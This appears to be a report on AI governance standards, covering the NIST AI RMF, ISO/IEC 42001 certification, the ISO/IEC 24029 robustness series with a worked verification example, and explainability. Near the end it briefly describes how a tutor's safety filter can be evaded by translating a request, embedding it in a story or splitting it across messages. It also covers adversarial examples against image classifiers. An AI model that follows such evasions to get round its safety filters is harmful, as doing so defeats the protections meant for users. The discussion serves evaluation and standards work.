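In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. The instruction did not mention thresholds, tests or the four functions. Under the plan, AI companies doing business with the government must also offer systems that reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas", according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

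It would change fairly little text. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the main part of the AI RMF. One govern category covers "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and under two subcategories, teams should be demographically diverse. Under one measure subcategory, organisations should assess the environmental impact of training and managing models. NIST may or may not treat this as a reference to climate change. Deleting all of this text would leave the steps for the chemistry tutor almost intact, although the company would have less reason to ask whether its team resembled the students who will use the product.

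A revision could affect the Generative AI Profile more than the framework, because three of the profile's 12 risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) deal with the subjects the White House objected to. However, the plan names only the framework, and NIST has not said whether it will also revise the profile. The future of the bias material is especially uncertain, because testing whether a system works equally well for different groups is an ordinary part of checking its performance, whatever one thinks of diversity policies.

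NIST has not published the revised framework. In March 2026 it listed the revision as future work in a presentation to its advisory committee. In August, NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt from the framework, still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. Organisations that build their policies on version 1.0 know that changes are coming but have no draft to prepare from.

Besides working on the two profiles, NIST has issued more specialised guidance, including the AI 800 series on evaluating and monitoring AI systems and an outline of security controls for particular uses of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft from November 2026, updates NIST's vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Hamin's four co-authors include researchers from Northeastern University and the UK AI Security Institute, and the draft is open for comment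 until 18 December. Its stated purpose is to "inform other standards" by giving people who work on AI security a common language. Unlike the AI RMF, it deals directly with published research, and a standards committee could reuse its definitions with little change.

### From the AI RMF to a consensus standard

NIST guidance becomes part of a standard only if a committee decides to use it, and the committee can do this in several ways.

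NIST's crosswalks map the AI RMF to other documents, so a company that already follows one can see what it still needs to do to follow another. The crosswalks are not evidence that either document influenced the other, because two groups of experts writing about risk independently will both say that someone should be responsible for it.

A citation is better evidence because it shows that a committee at least knew of the guidance. In its 2026 presentation on international standards, NIST says standards have "explicitly referenced" the AI RMF, but it does not name the standards or the clauses. A standard can also cite a document as background without taking anything from it.

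NIST staff can influence standards more directly by proposing text. The agency gathers opinions from American companies and researchers, settles on its own position and takes it to the committee. Its staff contribute to SC 42's ISO/IEC 25568, on addressing risks in generative AI systems, which covers much the same subject as the Generative AI Profile. They also work on ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to apply ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both projects are likely places for ideas from the AI RMF to appear. But ISO and IEC do not publish who wrote each clause, so an outsider trying to trace those ideas would have to compare successive drafts and comments, most of which only committee members can see.

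NIST drew several of the AI RMF's definitions from ISO and ISO/IEC documents. It adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, and took "risk tolerance" from an ISO vocabulary. Its definitions of safety, reliability, accuracy and robustness come from ISO/IEC TS 5723, published in 2022. No clause or definition can be shown to have passed from the AI RMF into an ISO/IEC document.

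NIST's definition of an AI system draws on two earlier ones. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines it as an "engineered system" that generates outputs for a set of human-defined objectives. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "machine-based system" instead. NIST combined the two terms into "an engineered or machine-based system" and kept the OECD's point that systems vary in how autonomously they work. It dropped ISO's condition that humans define the objectives. It also dropped "content" from ISO's examples of outputs, although content is what generative AI mainly produces.

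The dates explain part of this pattern. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, came out in February 2023, one month after the AI RMF, according to a timeline by Schlenoff, who works on standards for the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The ISO/IEC drafters could hardly have used NIST's final text, though they could have read the drafts. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, late enough that the AI RMF could have influenced it, but its committee had already done years of work by then. The generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 is a better test of NIST's influence, because NIST staff are contributing to it and the Generative AI Profile already existed while the committee was preparing the amendment.

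## ISO/IEC 42001 and the committee that wrote it

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics as the AI RMF, including who in an organisation is responsible for its AI systems and how the organisation assesses their risks. But national bodies voted on its text, and a company that follows it can hire an auditor to certify that it does.

A note to clause 4.1 of the standard also cites NIST's AI RMF for its description of the roles that organisations play in the life of an AI system, such as developer or customer. Notes in ISO standards contain no requirements, so a company can conform without using the AI RMF.

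### The committee

ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, called JTC 1. It proposed a subcommittee for AI in 2017, and that subcommittee, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 also took over JTC 1's earlier work on big data, and its catalogue still includes several big data standards.

SC 42 writes general AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields, such as railways or medical equipment. ANSI runs its secretariat. Wael Diab of the United States has chaired it from the start, and ISO lists Diab's term as running through the end of 2027.

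Experts draft the standards in working groups. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists five groups that belong to SC 42 alone and six joint ones with other committees.

| Group | Subject | Convenors from |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
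| WG 5 | Computational methods | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems | United Kingdom |
| JWG 3 | Health | Japan |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment working correctly | Italy |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | France, South Africa |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment | Switzerland, Australia |
| JWG 7 | Financial systems | Ireland, United States |

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed six published documents and 22 in development. By June 2026 its catalogue contained 43 published documents and 49 in development. SC 42's 2025 business plan gave a higher figure of 61 active projects, possibly because it included early work that the catalogue leaves out. The number of participating countries rose from 31 in December 2020 to 49 in September 2025, and the number of observers rose from 16 to 26. About a third of the members in September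 2025 were developing countries.

Each participating member has one vote on a draft, whatever the size of its AI industry. Observers can follow the work and comment. More than 800 experts contribute across the committee, and about 250 people attend its plenary meetings, half of them online.

SC 42 also has liaison organisations, which can see its documents and contribute but cannot vote. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. A researcher who wants to bring a result to SC 42 can work through a national body or one of these organisations. The OECD, another liaison, proposed a project that SC 42 has taken on.

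None of the working groups specialises in frontier AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) found that standards bodies had concentrated on AI in general, starting with terminology and then moving to management. It also explains that ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda. If SC 42 has no project on a safety topic, that may be because no member has proposed one.

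In 2025, WG 2 expected to look at data management for AI agents within 12 months. WG 5's plan listed a "potential AGI related topic" under work five or more years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people on most intellectual tasks.

### From proposal to publication

A full international standard normally goes through the stages below. The last column gives the dates for ISO/IEC 42001.

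| Stage | Purpose | Vote | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | Decide whether to start a project | Participating members vote, and enough of them must offer experts | Between April and October 2020 |
| Working draft | Write the text in a working group | No national vote | From October 2020 |
| Committee draft | Collect comments from the committee's national bodies | Consensus within the committee | By November 2022 |
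| Draft international standard | Put the text to ISO and IEC members | 12 weeks; at least 75% of votes cast | Open for British comment from November 2022 to January 2023 |
| Final draft | Confirm the finished text | 8 weeks; at least 75% of votes cast | 6 October to 1 December 2023 |
| Publication | Issue the standard | None | 18 December 2023 |

The 75% threshold comes from a summary by ISO (2022). If 40 countries vote on a draft, it passes with no more than ten votes against. ISO can therefore publish a standard that a small group of countries opposes.

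Work on ISO/IEC 42001 began in October 2019, when SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management-system standard for AI. In April 2020 the committee approved a justification study, which makes the case for a new standard. That October it approved the project plan and gave the drafting to WG 1.

The working and committee drafts took about two years. BSI, the British national body, issued the next draft for public comment on 14 November 2022 (*BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system*, 2022). Anyone could open a free account and comment until 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub's *Information Technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* page.

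OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks into the British comment period. The experts had therefore written most of the standard before such chatbots came into wide use. They still had time to change it, since the final vote did not open until October 2023.

ISO puts each project on an 18-, 24- or 36-month track, which sets the deadline for publication. The deadline for ISO/IEC 42001 was 26 August 2023, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), a catalogue entry with the standard's text. The project finished almost four months late. It was probably on the 36-month track, because counting back 36 months from the deadline gives a start in August 2020, between the justification study and the project plan.

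The two international ballots together last 20 weeks, a small part of the 38 months between the project plan and publication. WG 1 spent most of the rest writing the text and dealing with comments. Shorter ballots would have saved a few weeks, but a good first draft could have saved much more, which is the reasoning behind NIST's zero drafts.

A standard can also spread through national adoption after publication. India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in July 2024. European standards bodies have adopted it too, and Slovenia published its edition in May 2026, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Adoption alone does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the EU must also formally reference the standard.

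According to Fort, committees typically revise standards every five years, although they can start earlier. On a five-year schedule, a revision of ISO/IEC 42001 would begin around the end of 2028.

### Specifications, reports and faster routes

Fewer than half of SC 42's current projects are full standards. Of the 49 in ISO's catalogue in June 2026, 23 were standards or amendments to standards, 18 were technical specifications and eight were technical reports.

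Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements. A committee chooses this form when the subject is still developing or when there is not yet enough agreement for a standard. A technical specification could probably still count as a voluntary consensus standard under Circular A-119, which defines such standards by the process used to develop them.

SC 42 sometimes uses the three types as successive steps. On functional safety, it first published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, about the use of AI in equipment where a failure could hurt someone. It is now writing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The joint group responsible plans to discuss making it a full standard when it prepares the second edition.

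SC 42 is also replacing ISO/IEC TS 4213, the classifier test standard, with a full standard that covers additional tasks such as recommendation and clustering (sorting data into groups without labels).

SC 42's projects on generative AI risks, red-teaming and the testing of text-generating systems are all technical specifications. This form suits them because the methods are likely to change.

A document written elsewhere can skip the early stages. Under the fast-track procedure, a national body or an eligible liaison organisation submits an existing standard, which goes straight to a vote as a draft international standard. JTC 1 has a similar route for publicly available specifications. Once an outside organisation, often a consortium, is recognised as a submitter, it can send in its own specifications for a vote.

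Both routes could help AI safety research, because a specialist group could develop a test at its own speed before asking countries to approve it. They also partly address Updegrove's complaint about consortia, since a consortium's specification can become a consensus standard without the consortium rewriting all its rules. The disadvantage is that national bodies first see the document after its main choices have been made. They can comment on it and vote against it, but they have much less chance to shape it than they would in a working group.

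### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Clauses 4 to 10 set the requirements. They share their headings and some of their wording with ISO's other management-system standards, including ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of those can extend its procedures to AI.

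The company with the chemistry tutor would start by deciding which parts of its business and which AI systems its management system will cover. Its top management would then write an AI policy, give named people responsibility for the management system, and provide the staff and money to run it. The policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continually improving the management system.

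Next the company sets risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It estimates each risk's likelihood and its consequences for the company, individuals and society, then compares the result with the criteria. The method must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the company repeats it.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. A company's risk assessment for an AI tutor can therefore include the chance that the tutor loses money. A separate impact assessment focuses on the people and societies that the system may affect. It must cover the intended use and "foreseeable misuse", such as a student asking how to make a poisonous gas. The company must consider the results in its risk assessment.

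The company then chooses controls, meaning measures that change a risk or keep it in check. Annex A lists 38 of them, which cover subjects such as data, suppliers and information for users. Several bear directly on safety:

- a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system;
- documented measures for testing a system, with criteria for their use;
- monitoring of the system in operation, and event logs at least while it is in use;
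- a way for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents.

The company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It must compare the controls it chooses with the list and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each control it includes or leaves out. It might leave out a control on acquiring training data because it buys its model from another developer. It can also add its own controls, such as a filter for questions about toxic gases.

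Annex B gives advice on implementing the controls, such as letting staff report concerns confidentially or anonymously and protecting them from reprisals. This could matter at an AI developer where employees disagree with management about whether a model is safe. However, a company can leave this advice out without explaining why.

Designated managers must approve the plan for dealing with risks and accept any remaining risk. The company must then repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Impartial auditors must conduct internal audits, and top management must review the results. If the company finds that it has broken a requirement, it must correct the problem and consider whether to remove the cause.

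These duties are firmer than those in the AI RMF. A company can use parts of NIST's framework and ignore the rest, but it cannot claim to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without carrying out an internal audit. Under both documents, though, the company decides whether the tutor's four dangerous answers in 1,000 are too many.

### What a certificate shows

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which sends auditors to check the company's documents and practices. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies.

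SC 42 also wrote ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It is meant to ensure that auditors have specialist knowledge and carry out their audits consistently. It appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so earlier certificates came from auditors who had no international standard specific to auditing AI management systems.

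A certificate shows that the auditors found a working management system that met the requirements. Suppose the tutor company planned monthly tests but has no results for the past three months. An auditor can identify that failure without knowing chemistry. The auditor can also check whether someone had the authority to delay the product and whether managers saw the test results.

The value of a certificate depends on its scope, which the company chooses. Under ISO/IEC 42001's definitions, if only part of a larger company is in scope, "organization" means that part, and "top management" means the people who run that part. A developer could certify the division that sells a chatbot to businesses and leave out the laboratory that trains its next model. The standard requires the company to document the scope but not to publish that document.

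Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Anyone relying on such a certificate needs to know which activities and models it covers, when the last audit took place and, ideally, which controls the developer left out. The statement of applicability lists those omissions, but a company need not publish it.

Members of the public may also have trouble finding out what a certified company has promised to do. Fort points out that ISO and IEC keep most of their standards behind a paywall. In April 2023, however, SC 42 backed a request to make its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, free.

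### Certification and dangerous capabilities

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and it sets no limit on such capabilities. A certificate therefore probably reveals little about them.

A frontier developer might want to know whether its new model would help a novice make a pathogen. Under one of the Annex A controls, it would document its testing measures and the criteria for using them. It might run a months-long laboratory trial or give the model a short multiple-choice quiz. An auditor could object that the quiz does not give valid results, but would have no agreed test to compare it with.

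If the trial shows that the model helps a great deal, the developer compares the result with its own risk criteria. It could then add safeguards or cancel the release. It could also judge the remaining risk acceptable, have the designated managers approve that decision, and keep its certificate. Two certified developers could therefore reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

The usual reply is that management standards were never meant to measure what a product can do. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a bank that buys loan-screening software. A limit on biological capabilities would be irrelevant to almost all of these organisations. ISO 9001 similarly covers how a factory manages quality, and a buyer who wants to know how strong the factory's steel is needs a separate test.

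Management also affects whether testing does any good. A developer may have an excellent test for dangerous capabilities, but the test won't protect anyone if nobody runs it on the final model or if the results never reach the person who approves the release. An audit can find these failures. The impact assessment also has to cover foreseeable misuse, so a developer that had never considered whether its model could help an attacker would have difficulty defending its certificate.

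This reply is a good defence of the standard, but it accepts the critic's main point. A certificate is evidence that a developer has a process for dealing with dangerous capabilities, but not that the model lacks them or that the developer's limits are sensible. A government or customer who treats a certificate as proof that a model is safe is using the standard for something the committee did not design it to do.

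To certify a model itself, auditors would need a scheme for assessing AI systems as well as an agreed test and pass mark. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42007, which ISO had registered as a draft international standard by June 2026, gives guidance on designing such schemes.

Some governments want the committee to move faster on testing. In *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, Galvez (2026) reported on SC 42's plenary in Singapore that April. Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's media and technology regulator, told delegates that standard-setting could not "move at a glacial pace". Choy Sauw Kook, of the government agency Enterprise Singapore, argued that companies will adopt standards only if credible testing, certification and accreditation support them.

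A pass mark would be harder to agree on, because countries differ in how much risk they will accept. Fort suggested that a group of like-minded governments might be better able to set safety thresholds for frontier models. In Fort's judgement, a body with a membership as broad as SC 42's has high legitimacy but responds slowly and has less expertise in frontier AI. These ratings are not measurements, and SC 42 has since taken on more work on generative AI. But none of the 49 project titles in its June 2026 catalogue mentions dangerous capabilities or safety thresholds.

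## Neural network robustness: from verification research to ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 42001 sets rules for managing AI within an organisation, and SC 42 has also written documents on assessing the models themselves. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The series draws heavily on academic research that began with a strange weakness in image classifiers.

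### Adversarial examples and the first proofs

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with numerical settings, called parameters, that a computer adjusts during training. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Other networks often mislabeled the same altered images, including some networks trained on different data, so the cause was not one badly trained model.

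Over the next few years, researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers broke many of them with stronger attacks. A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed. Some researchers therefore looked for proofs that would cover every small change to an input.

Guy Katz and colleagues published one such method, Reluplex, in 2017. It works on networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. If you know which ReLUs output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n possible combinations of these states. Reluplex delays choosing between them and splits the problem into cases only when necessary.

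Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks with 300 ReLUs each, taken from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. They also showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on every large case.

In 2018 several groups gave up some precision for speed. Timon Gehr and colleagues adapted abstract interpretation, a technique for checking ordinary software. Their tool follows a simple shape containing all the possible inputs through the network, instead of following each input separately, and then checks whether everything in the final shape has the right label. The simplest shape is a set of intervals, one for each number in the calculation.

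### A worked example

Most of this research concerns local robustness, a property of a network at a given input x. The network is locally robust at x if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same class as x. Here ε (epsilon) is the largest change under consideration.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and two class scores:

- y = ReLU(2a − b + 0.5)
- z = ReLU(a + b)

The network picks the class with the higher score. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, y is 1.3 and z is 0.7, so it picks the first class. Could a small change to the inputs make it pick the second?

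Suppose each input can move by up to 0.1, so a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible y is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0, when a is smallest and b is largest. The highest possible z is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, when both are largest. Since y always exceeds z, the class cannot change. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges, which testing them one at a time could not do.

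The table repeats the calculation for larger changes.

| ε | Range of y | Range of z | Smallest true value of y − z | What the intervals show | Can the class change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 | Proof of robustness | No |
| 0.15 | 0.85 to 1.75 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.15 | Nothing, because the ranges overlap | No |
| 0.25 | 0.55 to 2.05 | 0.2 to 1.2 | −0.15 | Nothing, because the ranges overlap | Yes |

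At ε = 0.15 the network is robust, but the interval method fails to prove it. The method computes the ranges of y and z separately, so it compares the lowest y, which needs a = 0.35, with the highest z, which needs a = 0.65, although a cannot have both values at once. An exact method would compute the minimum of the difference, y − z = a − 2b + 0.5, which never falls below 0.15.

The interval method is therefore sound, meaning that the network is robust whenever the method proves it, but incomplete, meaning that it misses some robust cases. Here it can prove robustness only for ε below 0.12, although the predicted class stays the same for any ε below 0.2. The gap is usually wider in a deep network because each layer computes its bounds from the previous layer's overestimates.

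At ε = 0.25 the class can change. The inputs a = 0.25 and b = 0.45 give y = 0.55 and z = 0.70, so the network outputs the second class. This pair of inputs is a counterexample that anyone can check with a calculator.

### The three parts

SC 42 has divided the subject into three documents.

| Part | Subject | Type | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of methods | Technical report | Published 10 March 2021 |
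| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | International standard | Draft ballot 12 July to 4 October 2022; final draft registered January 2023; published 1 August 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft international standard | Project began 22 August 2023; draft registered 2 December 2025; ballot closed by 28 April 2026 |

Part 2 came out ten years after the discovery of adversarial examples and six years after Reluplex. Work on Part 3 began three weeks later, according to the German national body's entry. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian national body's entry, and ISO's own page still listed the project at that stage in June.

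Part 1 sorts methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen test data, formal methods prove a mathematical property over a whole set of inputs, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. ISO/IEC recommends combining them because each gives only a partial view. Part 1 describes adversarial examples as "built-in malfunctions" that are not simple to fix, and reports that known remedies are only partly effective.

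Part 1 also distinguishes a stable network, whose output stays the same when its input changes, from a robust one, which keeps performing well. A network that labels every image "car" is stable but almost useless. A proof of stability is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the network's original output was correct.

### What the committee kept from the research

Part 2 is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It is only 23 pages long, and researchers in the field would find much of it familiar.

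The committee kept the distinction between local and global robustness. Its example of a local property is that a network should still recognise a correctly classified picture of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. ISO/IEC points out that such a proof covers only that picture, not the others in the dataset. A global property holds for all possible inputs. It is easier to specify when each input has a meaning. An engineer can give a realistic range for every input to an aircraft collision avoidance system, but not for a single pixel in a photograph.

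The standard also kept the basic method. The user describes both the network and the requirement mathematically, then applies a formal method to check whether the network meets the requirement. The result is "either a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result", the same three outcomes as in the worked example. Without the inconclusive outcome, a company might report that its tool had found no problem when the tool had failed to reach an answer.

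ISO/IEC 24029 lists several research tools by name. For networks made of ReLUs and similar units, it lists solvers of the same type as Reluplex, along with CROWN and Fast-Lin, two 2018 methods that compute tighter bounds than plain interval arithmetic. It also covers other designs, including networks with mostly binary parameters, which a user can translate into a logical formula.

Part 2 also lets users choose from four properties to check. For each, it describes a criterion for judging whether the property holds over a given set of inputs.

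| Property | What the user checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same | A classifier gives every input in the set the same label |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies | A numerical prediction stays within set limits |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | A vehicle detector relies on the wheels |
| Reachability | Whether a system controlled by the network can get into certain states | An aircraft never reaches a collision |

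A user can run a stability check to test whether the output stays stable within a fixed limit, as in the worked example with ε = 0.1, or to find the largest stable region. For the tiny network, that region contains every change smaller than 0.2.

Academic papers usually define the permitted changes to an input by a distance such as ε, but Part 2 uses the broader idea of a domain, a set of possible inputs that the user describes by attributes such as the size of a face or the length of a sentence. This addresses a common criticism of robustness research. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 workshop report, observes that academic attacks on vision systems are often limited to small mathematical distances, while real cameras encounter rain, fog and objects that people have tampered with. An engineer who follows Part 2 may define a domain that includes fog but must then find numbers to describe the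 fog, and Part 2 does not explain how.

At least one apparent mistake got through consensus review. ISO/IEC defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. But according to a note that follows, a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its output when the input change is informative, which seems to be backwards.

### What the committee left open

The clauses that define these properties set no value for ε and no pass mark, and the 5-degree rotation is only an illustration. Under the stability clause, the user "shall" define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property to prove. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A user who compares two networks must use the same task, domain and objective for both.

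Under these rules, a company could not properly claim that its network is more stable than a rival's if it tested its own against a smaller change. But it could choose a very small ε for both networks, prove that both are stable, and satisfy the clause. It could also choose which images to start from, since the clause does not fix how many inputs a local check should cover or what share of them must pass.

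As with the AI RMF, the right numbers depend on the setting, and Part 2 applies to both medical scanners and self-driving cars. The research could not supply a general value either. Academic papers on image classifiers often limit the change in each pixel to 2 or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Using the same limits makes papers comparable, but they are not based on measurements of what attackers or bad weather can do.

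The omission matters more if a law relies on the standard. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, and SC 42 prepared Part 2 together with JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the Act. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 among the ISO/IEC standards that match a topic in the European Commission's request. JTC 21 can adopt such standards directly. Even if the EU formally referenced Part 2, somebody would still have to decide how much robustness is enough, because neither the research nor the standard specifies it.

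### Thresholds in Part 3

The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), goes further towards a pass mark. It requires users to set thresholds, justify them in writing and then test the network against them, but it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be.

One method in the ISO/IEC 24029 series measures how much performance drops between normal and difficult conditions. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95% of words right in a quiet room and 91% in a noisy one, a drop of four percentage points. The system counts as robust if the company's threshold is five points, but not if it is three. A poor recogniser that falls from 60% to 59% would look more robust than this one, so users also need to look at the starting performance.

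Another method is to apply many specific changes and count the failures. The draft's examples come from CheckList, a 2020 paper by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues. A tester might swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to the end of a message, and see whether the classification changes. The company decides beforehand what percentage of failures it will accept.

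For rare failures, the draft describes ways to estimate the probability that a random change to an input will make the network fail. Unlike a proof that no failure exists within the chosen limits, an estimate can show only that failures are probably rare. A weakness that affects one input in a billion hardly matters if the changes are random, but an attacker may search for exactly that input. The draft covers deliberate attacks separately, with a measure of how often a network misclassifies inputs after an attack of limited size, with the limit again chosen by the user.

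Of two other methods, one estimates how close a network is to changing its decision, and the other estimates how simple the shape of its output is. Both are suitable only for comparing models, and ISO/IEC advises against using either as an absolute measure of robustness.

The draft is still stricter than the AI RMF, because a company has to set its threshold before the final tests and explain it. A company can partly get around this, because it may wait until development to set the threshold, after measuring how well the system performs. It could then pick a number it already expects to meet, although it would have to justify the choice in writing.

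Part 3 also gives unusually clear evidence of research reaching a standard. Ten of the 18 entries in its bibliography are research papers, published between 2016 and 2025. CheckList went from paper to draft standard in a little over five years. Readers can trace a method in Part 3 to its source, which is rarely possible for the management clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

### Large networks and language models

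Formal proofs remain difficult for large networks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. It concludes that formal verification "suffers from serious scalability challenges" and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as formulas. The participants included a verification researcher, Huan Zhang, who led the development of CROWN. In its December 2025 draft of Part 3, SC 42 gives a similar reason for writing the document, describing the inputs of many neural networks as too varied to explore exhaustively.

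The scope of the series does not exclude large language models, which are neural networks. Part 2 has a clause on transformers, the design that most language models use. A transformer processes text with self-attention, in which each part of the input affects how the network treats the other parts. ISO/IEC calls self-attention layers the hardest part to verify and describes one method, which breaks each layer into smaller operations and handles them one at a time. Part 2 also states that most current networks consist of ReLUs and similar units, the easiest kind to verify, but this description does not fit transformers.

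The draft of Part 3 covers language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but it does not mention large language models. It leaves general performance measures for language tasks to a separate SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 23282.

Size is only part of the difficulty. Local robustness also assumes that the user can say which inputs count as close to x and which outputs count as the same, and both are hard to say for a chatbot. Suppose the company with the chemistry tutor adds a filter that labels each question "allowed" or "blocked", and the filter correctly blocks a question about making a poisonous gas. The filter is a classifier, so the company could use Part 2 to define stability for it. If the question has 60 letters, there are 1,500 ways to replace one letter with another, and the company could test them all. There are about 1.1 million ways to replace two letters and 535 million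 ways to replace three, so a proof would soon become more attractive than testing.

But a student who wants the recipe could also ask in French, put the question inside a story or spread it over several messages. These versions differ from the original by far more than three letters, though they ask for the same thing. To cover them in a proof, the company would need a mathematical description of every text with that meaning. No such description exists, so a correct proof about spelling mistakes would still miss most of the danger.

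The tutor's answers raise a similar problem. A language model can word a safe refusal in thousands of ways, so the company cannot require identical output. It has to require every answer to be safe, and somebody must define "safe" precisely enough for a computer to check. The company could use the approach in Part 3 by collecting many rewordings, counting the dangerous answers and comparing the rate with a threshold, but the result would depend heavily on how inventive the testers were.

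The series is therefore most useful for narrower systems, such as factory vision systems, where engineers know what the inputs look like and what the right answer is.

### Explainability: a catalogue without a test

The relevance property in Part 2 is close to interpretability, another area of safety research, which studies why models behave as they do. ISO/IEC warns that relevance, unlike stability, can lead to debate among the experts who evaluate it. They can check directly whether a counterexample changes the class, but two networks may rely on very different parts of an image and both be acceptable. ISO/IEC suggests settling such disputes through a procedure such as a vote.

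SC 42 has dealt with the wider subject in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254. It had a deadline of 11 November 2024, and ISO/IEC published it on 5 September 2025, almost ten months late. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) describes its contents as a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches". It groups the approaches into four families:

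- empirical analysis, such as studying a model's errors or removing one component to see what changes;
- post hoc methods, which analyse a model after training;
- components that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules;
- designs that make a system show more of its work, for instance by processing a task in several steps.

The specification helps users choose among these approaches, and its stated purpose is to describe them and guide their use. It has a clause on evaluating explanations but does not set a test that every explanation must pass.

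People want explanations for different purposes. A developer fixing a fault needs to know how the system works internally, while someone who was refused a loan wants to know what to change before applying again. ISO/IEC accepts that an explanation for the applicant may put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That explanation would then score lower on a test designed for the developer's, even if it was exactly what the applicant needed.

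Researchers also differ on whether "explainability" and "interpretability" mean the same thing. The committee chose "explainability" as an umbrella term and defined it as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. NIST puts explainability in the tier of topics it considers least ready for standards.

The specification does define some properties that a future test could measure, such as behavioural accuracy, which is how well an explanation matches the system's actual decisions. Suppose a bank explains that its system refuses anyone who earns less than £20,000. An auditor could apply this rule to 1,000 past applications and find that it matches the system's decision in 930 of them. The explanation would score 93%, but it could still be wrong about the cause, because the system might be using postcodes that correlate with income.

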